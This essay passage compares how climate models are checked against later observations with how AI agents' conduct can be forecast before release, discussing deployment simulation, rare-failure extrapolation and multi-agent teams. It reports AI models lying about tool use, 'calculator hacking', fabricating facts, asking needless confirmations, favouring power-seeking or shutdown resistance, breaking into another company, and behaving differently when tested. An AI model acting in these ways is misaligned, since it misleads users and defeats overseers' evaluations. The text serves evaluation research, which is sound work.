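The three are more useful together because they have different weaknesses. Scientists may have adjusted a climate model until it matched the record, but that wouldn't explain why basic physics also implies warming. Basic physics, however, doesn't settle how much warming to expect.

Stainforth and colleagues also list physical understanding, realistic simulation of the relevant processes and agreement among differently built climate models as sources of confidence, but they deny that these justify precise probabilities. The two papers seem compatible as long as the conclusion is something like "substantial further warming" rather than "a 70% chance of 2.5 to 3.1°C".

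### How old projections fared

One way around the problem of timing is to check the forecasts of climate models that nobody uses anymore. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) did this for global average temperature in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. Their main analysis compares 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observations, starting from each projection's publication and running until 2017 or until the projection ended.

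In a direct comparison, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projections were too high and three were too low.

A direct comparison can be unfair, however, to a projection whose assumed forcings didn't come about. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing, using a quantity they call the implied transient climate response:

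implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in human-caused forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square meter. Suppose a projection showed 1.0°C of warming from 2.0 watts of extra forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.8°C from 1.6 watts. The projection was 25% too warm, but both results imply 1.85°C of warming per doubling, so the error came from the forcing assumed in the projection, and the climate model's response to that forcing was correct.

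After this correction, 14 of the 17 were consistent. The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcings grew 27% faster than the real ones, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Adjusting for this leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty. *Model-Observation Comparisons* (2017, last updated January 2026), a page on the climate science blog RealClimate, puts the scenario's warming since 1984 at 0.29°C per decade and the observed warming at 0.23°C.

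The correction made five more projections consistent with observations and one inconsistent, a net gain of four. The latter was J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, whose score fell from 0.91 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. Like several others from the 1970s, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, ignoring the delay while the oceans absorb heat. It therefore projected too much warming for a given forcing, but it also left out every forcing except carbon dioxide, and the two errors offset each other. The average score across all 17 projections was 0.69 both before and after the correction, because it raised some scores and lowered others.

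RealClimate (2019) concluded from these results that current climate models are probably "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". That is fair for global temperature, though Mitchell's projection shows why "mostly" is needed. The results are stronger evidence than a match with old data, because the forecasts were made before the observations. In the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so nobody could have produced these projections by extending the recent trend.

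These 17 projections still provide less evidence than 17 separate tests would. They all concern the same few decades on the same planet, and three come from Hansen's 1988 paper. Many came from simple energy-balance calculations rather than the large climate models that scientists use for regional questions. The record therefore supports the physics that old and new climate models share, but provides little evidence about the parts that are new. It is also easy to be more accurate than a forecast of "no change" once the world has started to warm.

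### Other quantities, other records

By 2025, scientists had enough observations to check climate models on much more than global temperature. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) sorts 27 quantities by how well the models reproduce their observed trends, and lists ten successes, seven partial successes, six discrepancies and four uncertain cases. These numbers aren't a success rate, because discrepancies are easier to publish than successes, and a search through enough regions and periods will turn up some discrepancies by chance.

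The successes include global average temperature, the amount of water vapor in the air, and the growing frequency of marine heatwaves. The most prominent failure is the pattern of temperature across the tropical Pacific. Most climate models show the eastern side warming faster than the west in recent decades, which would weaken the contrast between them, but the contrast grew. Of 495 simulations of 1979 to 2023, only one had a trend in this contrast as large as the average estimate from a leading set of observations, and only 20 exceeded the lowest estimate in that set.

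Climate models tend to reproduce the global average warming but warm the tropical Pacific too much, so their global accuracy may depend partly on errors elsewhere that offset the excess. Arctic sea ice is a clearer case of offsetting errors. Simpson and colleagues cite a study of an earlier generation of climate models, in which only the simulations that warmed the globe too much matched the observed loss of ice.

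A model can also appear to fail because of problems in the observations. Researchers reported that cold extremes in the northern winter had become more common, contrary to what climate models showed. The discrepancy disappeared when a later team accounted for changes in where measurements were taken.

The Pacific problem was still the main one at the 2026 CMIP conference. An account of one session (CMIP, 2026) describes promising results from simulations with a much finer grid, about a tenth of a degree in the ocean and a quarter of a degree in the atmosphere. One possible explanation is that coarser models produce a spurious belt of rain in the southeastern Pacific, which blocks an influence that would otherwise cool the east. So far, only a few climate models have run at this finer resolution. If this explanation holds up, the coarser models were inadequate in a way that adjusting their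 settings could not have fixed.

A newer concern is Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. Satellites show that it has more than doubled in two decades. In 2023 it reached 1.8 watts per square meter, twice what climate models had estimated, according to Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*. The article reports a 2026 study in which Seiji Yukimoto and colleagues compared 15 climate models with satellite data for 2001 to 2024 and found that none fully captured the increase.

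At the CMIP session, another researcher showed that climate models can produce a one-off jump in temperature like that of 2023, when a long La Niña (a cool phase of the tropical Pacific) gave way to a warm El Niño. Both findings can be true, because a simulation may include a jump of the right size and still warm too slowly over the long term.

The underestimate's implications for the future depend on its cause. If the imbalance grew because countries cut the air pollution that makes clouds more reflective, the growth should slow once pollution levels off. If clouds are instead responding to the warming itself, the imbalance could keep growing. Yukimoto told Live Science that the study's results contradict the second explanation, but the uncertainty about clouds and aerosols remains large. A good record on temperature doesn't show which explanation is right, even though the energy imbalance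 drives the warming.

### Ancient climates as a harder test

Conditions in the distant past were much further from today's. Scientists estimate ancient temperatures and carbon dioxide levels from proxies, such as the chemistry of fossil shells and the shapes of fossil leaves. Hargreaves and Annan (2014), in *Can we trust climate models?*, treat these climates as an out-of-sample test, because research centers usually simulate them only after they finish developing a model. At least for centers that work this way, this weakens the premise that all data about the past have already guided the model's construction.

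The early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, is one of the hardest of these tests. The poles had no ice, and rainforests grew in the tropics. In *High climate sensitivity in CMIP6 model not supported by paleoclimate*, Jiang Zhu, Christopher Poulsen and Bette Otto-Bliesner (2020) used the period to test CESM2, a leading American climate model with a climate sensitivity of 5.3°C. Ten of the 27 CMIP6 models had sensitivities above 4.5°C, the top of the range for most earlier models, so it mattered whether such values were realistic.

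CESM2 simulated an Eocene at least 6°C warmer on average than the geological evidence indicates, according to UCAR. Tropical land temperatures in the simulation exceeded 55°C, which is too hot for photosynthesis, although fossils show that forests grew there. The previous version of the model, with a climate sensitivity of 4.2°C, had simulated the Eocene remarkably well.

*Modeling Past Hothouse Climates as a Means for Assessing Earth System Models* (Zhu, Poulsen and Otto-Bliesner, 2024) later compared three generations of the same climate model. It estimates that the real Eocene averaged 28.3 ± 2.5°C, with carbon dioxide at roughly four to nine times its preindustrial level.

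| Version | Climate sensitivity | Eocene at 3 times preindustrial carbon dioxide | Eocene at 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCSM4 (oldest) | 3.2°C | 20.3°C | 23.8°C (interpolated) |
| CESM1 | 4.2°C | 24.9°C | 29.9°C |
| CESM2 (newest) | 6.1°C on the coarser grid used here | 32.5°C | No stable result |

The climate model CESM2 produced temperatures that were too high even with less carbon dioxide than the evidence suggests, and at four times the preindustrial level, its simulated temperature kept rising until the program crashed. Each generation of the model had matched satellite observations of today's clouds better than the last, but this improvement on the modern record came with a worse result far outside it.

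Zhu and colleagues then looked for the cause by replacing CESM2's cloud formulas with older ones. With carbon dioxide at its preindustrial level, the choice of formula changed the average temperature by less than 2°C. At six times that level, the average temperature in the standard version passed 42°C within a century, while a version with an older formula for turbulence in the lowest layer of air settled near 31°C. Tests in a climate like today's could hardly have revealed the fault.

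They also describe a simpler example of failed extrapolation. To save time, some climate models use a precomputed table of how strongly gases absorb heat instead of calculating it. One widely used table covered only a narrow range of temperatures, based on the present climate, and its errors become large at surface temperatures above about 27°C.

A different ancient climate can expose different faults. CESM2 is also too cold when it simulates the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2* attributes that error to the formulas for cloud droplets and ice, which mattered less in the Eocene. After Zhu and colleagues corrected the ice formulas and adjusted the turbulence, CESM2 matched both periods and its sensitivity fell to 3.0°C. Neither period is now an out-of-sample test for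 that version.

Evidence from the Eocene is more useful for ruling out extreme climate models than for choosing among moderate ones. CESM1 fits the evidence with a climate sensitivity of 4.2°C and the adjusted CESM2 fits it with 3.0°C, while CCSM4, at 3.2°C, simulates an Eocene that is too cold. One reason is that the Eocene differed from today in more than carbon dioxide, since the continents were in other places and there were no ice sheets to reflect sunlight.

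Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, show how much such differences can matter. They studied the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago with carbon dioxide near today's level. Their reasoning starts from a simple relation:

climate sensitivity = F ÷ L

Climate sensitivity is F/L, where F is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide and L is the extra heat that the Earth sheds for each degree of warming. To use illustrative values, if F is 3.7 watts per square meter, an L of 0.8 gives a sensitivity of 4.6°C and an L of 1.3 gives 2.8°C. L depends on where the warming happens. Smaller ice sheets and different land and vegetation concentrated the Pliocene's warming in the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic, where it thinned the low clouds that reflect sunlight. L was therefore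 smaller than it would be for warming caused by carbon dioxide alone.

Recent Pliocene temperature estimates, taken at face value, implied a climate sensitivity of 4.8°C. After correcting for the pattern of warming and adding evidence from the last ice age, Cooper and colleagues estimated 2.8°C, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0°C. CESM1's value lies just above that range, even though the model did so well on the Eocene. The correction is persuasive, but it comes from simulations with five atmospheric climate models, so scientists need climate models to interpret some of the evidence they use to test them.

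### What an AI evaluator would need

The record of climate models supports some projections much more than others. Projections of global average temperature have a history of successful forecasts, a physical explanation and at least rough support from ancient climates. Projections of the pattern of tropical Pacific warming have none of these so far. Hargreaves and Annan similarly trust the projected global warming and the faster warming of land and high latitudes, but find little evidence that predictions are trustworthy at fine spatial scales or over periods of a few years to a decade.

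None of these works discusses AI, but the same standard can be applied to the water utility. To claim that past accuracy supports a projection of the agent's conduct, an evaluator would need a record of forecasts about the same kind of conduct. Accurate forecasts of low-pressure breaches wouldn't support a forecast about the firefighting reserve, just as a climate model's accurate global average doesn't support its results for the Pacific.

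The evaluator would also have to write down each forecast and its assumed conditions beforehand, then record the actual conditions. Suppose that, for the trial summer when the agent only makes recommendations, the evaluator expects operators to leave 40 of its requests unanswered and forecasts that the agent will recommend using the reserve anyway in four of those cases. If operators instead leave 80 requests unanswered and the agent makes eight such recommendations, the forecast number is half the actual number, but the forecast rate of 1 in 10 is right. If they leave 20 unanswered and the agent makes four such recommendations, the forecast number is right even though the rate is wrong, as with Mitchell's projection. The evaluator could not tell whether the rate was right from a log that recorded only the number of recommendations.

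Some of the forecasts should cover conditions harsher than any the evaluator has yet seen. An evaluator could use ordinary summers to forecast the AI's behavior in a dry one, then use the dry summer to forecast its behavior in a drier one. Each forecast should also be more accurate than one that assumes last summer's rate will repeat.

The record would have to be fairly long. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, 29 independent forecasts in a row must all be correct to show with 95% confidence that the method is that reliable. Unlike climate scientists, AI evaluators could get independent tests by pooling forecasts from many utilities. Developers could also add to the record before release by replaying old conversations to a new AI model.

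Because developers replace AI models so often, a record of accurate predictions would support the evaluation method rather than any particular model, and the evaluator would need a reason to think the method still works on the next model. Shared physics provides much of that reason for climate models, but two AI models with different training may have nothing comparable.

The utility's closest equivalent to the Eocene may be a drought emergency in another city. If the same agent had worked through a worse drought there, its logs would come from conditions closer to those the evaluator is concerned about, though with different pipes, operators and hospitals. The evaluator would have to allow for those differences, as Cooper and colleagues did for the ice sheets. Good conduct in the other city would be only moderately reassuring, since the agent may have behaved well only because the operators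 there answered faster. The utility could more easily act on evidence of an unapproved withdrawal, because it could recreate the circumstances in its own simulator before giving the agent control of the valves.

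## Forecasting an AI model's conduct after release

OpenAI has begun to keep the kind of record that the water utility's evaluator lacks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method for estimating, before a new AI model is released, how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. The paper compares the method's forecasts with what the AI models later did.

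### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the AI model now in service. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased AI model writes the next reply to each of these openings.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
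4. AI graders with fixed instructions for each kind of misbehavior label the replies. The share they flag becomes the forecast, and the researchers freeze it.
5. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new AI model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

If the new AI model answers 200,000 openings and a grader flags 50 replies as harassment, the forecast is 25 cases per 100,000 replies.

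Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each forecast needs conversations with an earlier AI model, so the four releases gave three forecasts. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

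All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining chats.

The team reconstructed its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts publicly on March 6, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, so the April forecasts weren't strictly pre-release. But nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced those forecasts.

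### How the forecasts turned out

The simulation was good at predicting whether disallowed content would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier AI models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the existing test seven times. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the existing test 16 times.

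The forecast rates were also fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold. An error of that size means forecasting either 15 cases or about 7 when the real number is 10. Across 20 categories in three releases (60 pairs), the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate well with the outcome. For the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change since GPT-5.2.

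| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team had registered a formal test against the no-change assumption. It scored each forecast by how improbable the forecast made the observed count:

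score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies sampled after release, and K is the number of those the grader flagged. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no evidence that it beats assuming no change (p-value 0.66). The result had looked more favorable to the simulation (p-value 0.20) until the team found a transcription error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was.

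Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to how little changed between the two releases. The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This counts in the simulation's favor, but the no-change assumption is bound to do badly in categories picked because they changed. A developer deciding whether to release a model has only the forecast and can't know which rates will change. Going by the published rates, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories for GPT-5.4. Five moved in the forecast direction, while harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking moved the other way.

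The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the AI model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, at 21 times the forecast rate. They accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. The method was better at detecting that the behavior existed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found it when they later ran their audit on a simulation of that release.

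### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change after the release. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 also answer openings from its own real conversations. If R is the rate from that replay, then:

forecast ÷ real rate = (R ÷ real rate) × (forecast ÷ R)

In the first ratio, the AI model and the mix of conversations stay the same, so any difference comes from the test environment. In the second, only the conversations differ.

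The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error (21 ÷ 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was reply-generating software that differed from ChatGPT's own, which they say they have since fixed.

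The two errors can also cancel, as they did in Mitchell's climate projection. Separating them requires conversations with the new AI model, so this check comes too late to inform the release decision. But a developer could run the same replay beforehand on the outgoing AI model, whose real rates it already knows. A large mismatch between the replayed and real rates would suggest a problem with the environment. However, the new AI model may use its tools differently and run into faults that the old one never encountered.

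Developers can't safely give an untested AI model access to live systems, so they have to simulate its tools. This is hard because a tool's output depends on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the team had another AI model simulate the tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to the network. An AI judge then compared real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The more useful evidence is that GPT-5.4's misconduct rates in simulated coding work roughly matched its real ones, because a simulation can look real to a judge and still produce the wrong rates.

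### The resemblance to weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have an archive of past forecasts and work in conditions that resemble earlier ones, which Stainforth and colleagues see as advantages over climate projection. The method of Williams and colleagues shares both advantages, though they don't make the comparison themselves. GPT-5.4 came out about three months after GPT-5.2, most people presumably kept asking for the same sorts of help, and the outcomes were available within weeks.

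The archive still covers only three releases from one company, and one fault in the test environment can distort the results in many categories at once, so the 60 pairs provide less evidence than 60 independent forecasts would. Weather forecasters also expect a forecast to beat the assumption that tomorrow will be like today, and deployment simulation hasn't yet passed the equivalent test.

Forecasting a model's conduct after release will become more informative if developers keep publishing forecasts and outcomes. In the system card for GPT-5.4, a safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate its harassment policy. That implies about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs, and Williams and colleagues later measured 63. OpenAI has since made the method part of how it describes new releases. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation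 of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as its predecessor. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

An experiment with older conversations gives some idea of how much the similarity matters. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these conversations as openings, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. That is a modest loss of accuracy for conversations about two years out of date, so outsiders can make rough forecasts without OpenAI's private data.

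However, errors vary widely around this average, depending on the kind of conduct. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models on WildChat and singled out six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats (two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages), so it contains little of the work in which those failures occur.

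### What the water utility could borrow

The water utility could use much of the same procedure. Its evaluator could replay last summer's operator messages to a new version of the agent, keep the grader's instructions fixed, register a forecast and compare it with next summer's log. The evaluator could also replay the current agent on its own log to look for faults in the simulated pipes and valves. Using real messages has another advantage, since GPT-5.2 took replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

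The utility would have far less data. Suppose operators send the agent 30 messages a day, or about 11,000 a year. OpenAI says its method, as tested, can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The utility would need about 18 years to collect 200,000 messages.

Replaying one reply at a time is also a poor way to predict how an agent will run a water system. If the new agent opens a valve on Monday that the old one left shut, the reservoir is lower on Tuesday, and the operator's messages in the old log no longer fit the situation. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, but most chats don't involve anything like a reservoir's level, which depends on every earlier decision.

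The sample of conversations is the hardest part to replace, because the log has none from a record drought. For failures that are merely rare, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the risky conversations and correcting for it. If one message in 1,000 concerns the firefighting reserve, the evaluator could replay every such message and give each a smaller weight in the final failure rate. This makes better use of the existing messages, but it can't supply ones that nobody has sent.

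### What zero failures can show

Suppose the evaluator writes drought messages instead, runs 10,000 trials and sees no breach. If each trial has the same probability p of a breach and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

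The bound is about 3 in 10,000. For large numbers of trials, it is close to 3 divided by the number of trials. A perfect record in 10,000 trials is therefore compatible with 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every breach. If it misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

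An audit for unknown kinds of misbehavior needs an even larger margin, because it may overlook a single strange reply. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, the simple bound would be around 4 conversations per million. Williams and colleagues assumed only that their audit would notice a new kind of misbehavior if it appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. They could therefore rule out only kinds that occur in more than about 29 conversations per million.

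Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the 10,000 trials are 100 drills run 100 times each, and the agent does the same thing whenever it sees the same drill, the evaluator has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%.

The trials must also come from the same distribution as the real uses, meaning the same kinds of situation in the same proportions. Suppose 2% of real uses involve a situation that is missing from the trials, such as a hospital without water and an operator who doesn't answer. The trials give no information about that 2%, so the agent might break a rule every time. The most that the evaluator can then say about the overall rate is:

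0.98 × 0.0003 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.0203

The bound has risen from 3 in 10,000 to about 203 in 10,000, and more trials of the old kind would hardly lower it. To lower it substantially, the evaluator has to test the missing situation or find another reason to expect the agent to behave well in it.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

An evaluator can learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how likely each prompt was to produce one. An AI model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the share of answers that show a given behavior the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly look safe if the evaluator tries it once. Repeated sampling can reveal the risk, and researchers can calculate the probability of a specific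 answer directly from the AI model.

Most of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger set of prompts will tend to contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that this growth is often regular enough to extrapolate. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, then for large n:

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

The researchers estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, and implies that every tenfold increase in prompts shrinks −log Q by the same factor.

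Suppose Q is 10⁻⁶ for the worst prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 should then produce the behavior with a probability of 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%. The behavior would probably not have appeared in a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer to each.

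Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is a substantial improvement, because forecasts that are too low are more dangerous. Still, the average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Many of these errors involved probabilities too small to matter much in practice.

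The researchers also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and tested whether any would lead an AI model to choose a harmful action, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test set had made the harmful choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The questions were multiple-choice, and Jones and colleagues warn that an AI model may act differently when it has more freedom.

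The method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They expect the method to work at larger scales but haven't shown that it does.

The utility could use this approach to study how wording affects the agent. It could write 1,000 versions of an operator's message for a drought drill, run each version many times and estimate how risky the worst of 100,000 versions would be. It would probably learn more this way than from 10,000 single trials. But the forecast would cover only unusual messages in the kind of drought the drill describes. A record drought changes the inflow, the operators' workload and the pressure from the hospital all at once. No sample of messages from ordinary summers includes those conditions, so extrapolating further from one would not cover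 them.

### When one agent becomes several

Conditions can also change because the utility adds more agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same AI model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because no program could meet both targets. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

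With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable AI model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's, or about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models and five points or less with the two weakest models.

The results of a second job contradicted the idea that teams are riskier with more capable AI models. The agents built a program to recommend news articles, with a limit on misinformation and a target for page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An evaluator who had measured the gap only on this task would have expected Mythos Preview to do fine on the sepsis task.

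In the sepsis task, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the five AI models. Much of this gap came from agents in teams keeping to their own part of the work. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. These behaviors explained less of the gap in the news task. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help in either task. A written safety specification, combined with one agent that had the authority to fix any part of the program, helped most.

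The study used only Claude models, with about 30 runs per combination. Its impossible pairs of goals may also have made the gaps larger than in easier work. Even so, the single-agent results would have predicted the teams' behavior poorly.

Agents that work for different people run into other problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result and the teams achieved 30%, even though their agents could message one another. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

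Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured how well groups of agents performed rather than whether agents broke rules, so their results bear less directly on the firefighting reserve. They show that an evaluator can't correct for teamwork by subtracting a fixed amount. At a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. When the information about each patient arrived in pieces, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded 57% of the time, against 93% for the single agent. When it arrived all at once, the teams succeeded 93% of the time and the single agent 97%. Better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams at the clinic from 71% to 95%, above their single agent's 84%.

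Counting agents' individual choices may not reveal differences in how groups of agents perform. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that shared resources to complete up to eight jobs. When every agent in a group saw the same number in its instructions, agents running on the AI model Sol requested resource A 160 times out of 216. When each saw a different number, they requested it 158 times. But none of the groups in the first condition completed all eight jobs, while nine groups in the second did. The agents made nearly the same choices overall, but the mix of choices within each group differed, which changed the results.

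Large groups of agents have also surprised their own developer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in at another company during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that sophisticated agents sharing a limited resource did worse than simple ones when the resource was scarce and better when it was plentiful. If that holds for water, a utility that compares two agents in a wet year could pick the wrong one for a drought.

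Suppose the utility has one agent run the pumps, another manage the reservoirs and a third send messages to operators, and each has passed 10,000 trials alone. The bound of 3 in 10,000 applies only to each agent working alone, so it doesn't cover cases where the pump agent assumes that the message agent has obtained approval and the message agent assumes that nobody has touched the reserve. The evaluator would have to repeat the drills with all three agents together, and include any agent that a neighboring city uses to draw on the same river.

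## Tests affected by tuning, training data or awareness of testing

The utility's drills are useful only if a good result comes from good conduct. It can also have other causes, and three of them are easy to confuse:

- Double-counting: an evaluator uses the same data to build an evaluation and to check it. The utility's engineer might adjust the simulated network until the evaluation reproduces last summer's breaches, then cite the match as evidence that the evaluation works.
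- Contamination: the AI model learned the test or its answers in training. The developer might have trained the agent on the utility's own drought drills.
- Evaluation awareness: the AI model recognizes that someone is testing it. This becomes a problem if the agent then acts differently, for example by leaving the firefighting reserve alone in a drill and draining it in a real drought.

Double-counting is a mistake in the evaluation, while contamination and awareness concern the agent. New drills remove contamination, at least until a developer trains on them, but an agent may still recognize a new drill as a test. Climate scientists have argued about double-counting for decades, but they have no equivalent of the other two problems because the atmosphere can't be trained.

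### How scientists tune a climate model

Without tuning, a climate model would drift from the Earth's actual climate, so every research center adjusts some uncertain settings to keep the average temperature stable. The centers disagree about whether to also tune their models to match the warming since the 19th century. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*, describe how the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg tuned its model to match that warming.

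In 2013, the institute corrected several programming errors in its atmospheric model and found that its climate sensitivity had doubled, from about 3.5 to 7°C. Low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight, now disappeared too readily as the simulated world warmed. The previous version had already overestimated 20th-century warming, so the new one was bound to overestimate it more. The team decided to aim for a sensitivity of about 3°C.

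The usual way to measure a climate model's sensitivity takes weeks or months of computing. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a shortcut that ran overnight. They simulated the atmosphere alone for ten years, once with normal sea temperatures and once with the sea surface 4°C warmer, and calculated L, the extra heat that the planet sheds per degree of warming. Climate sensitivity is inversely proportional to L, so:

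new sensitivity ≈ 3.5°C × (L in the old version ÷ L in the new version)

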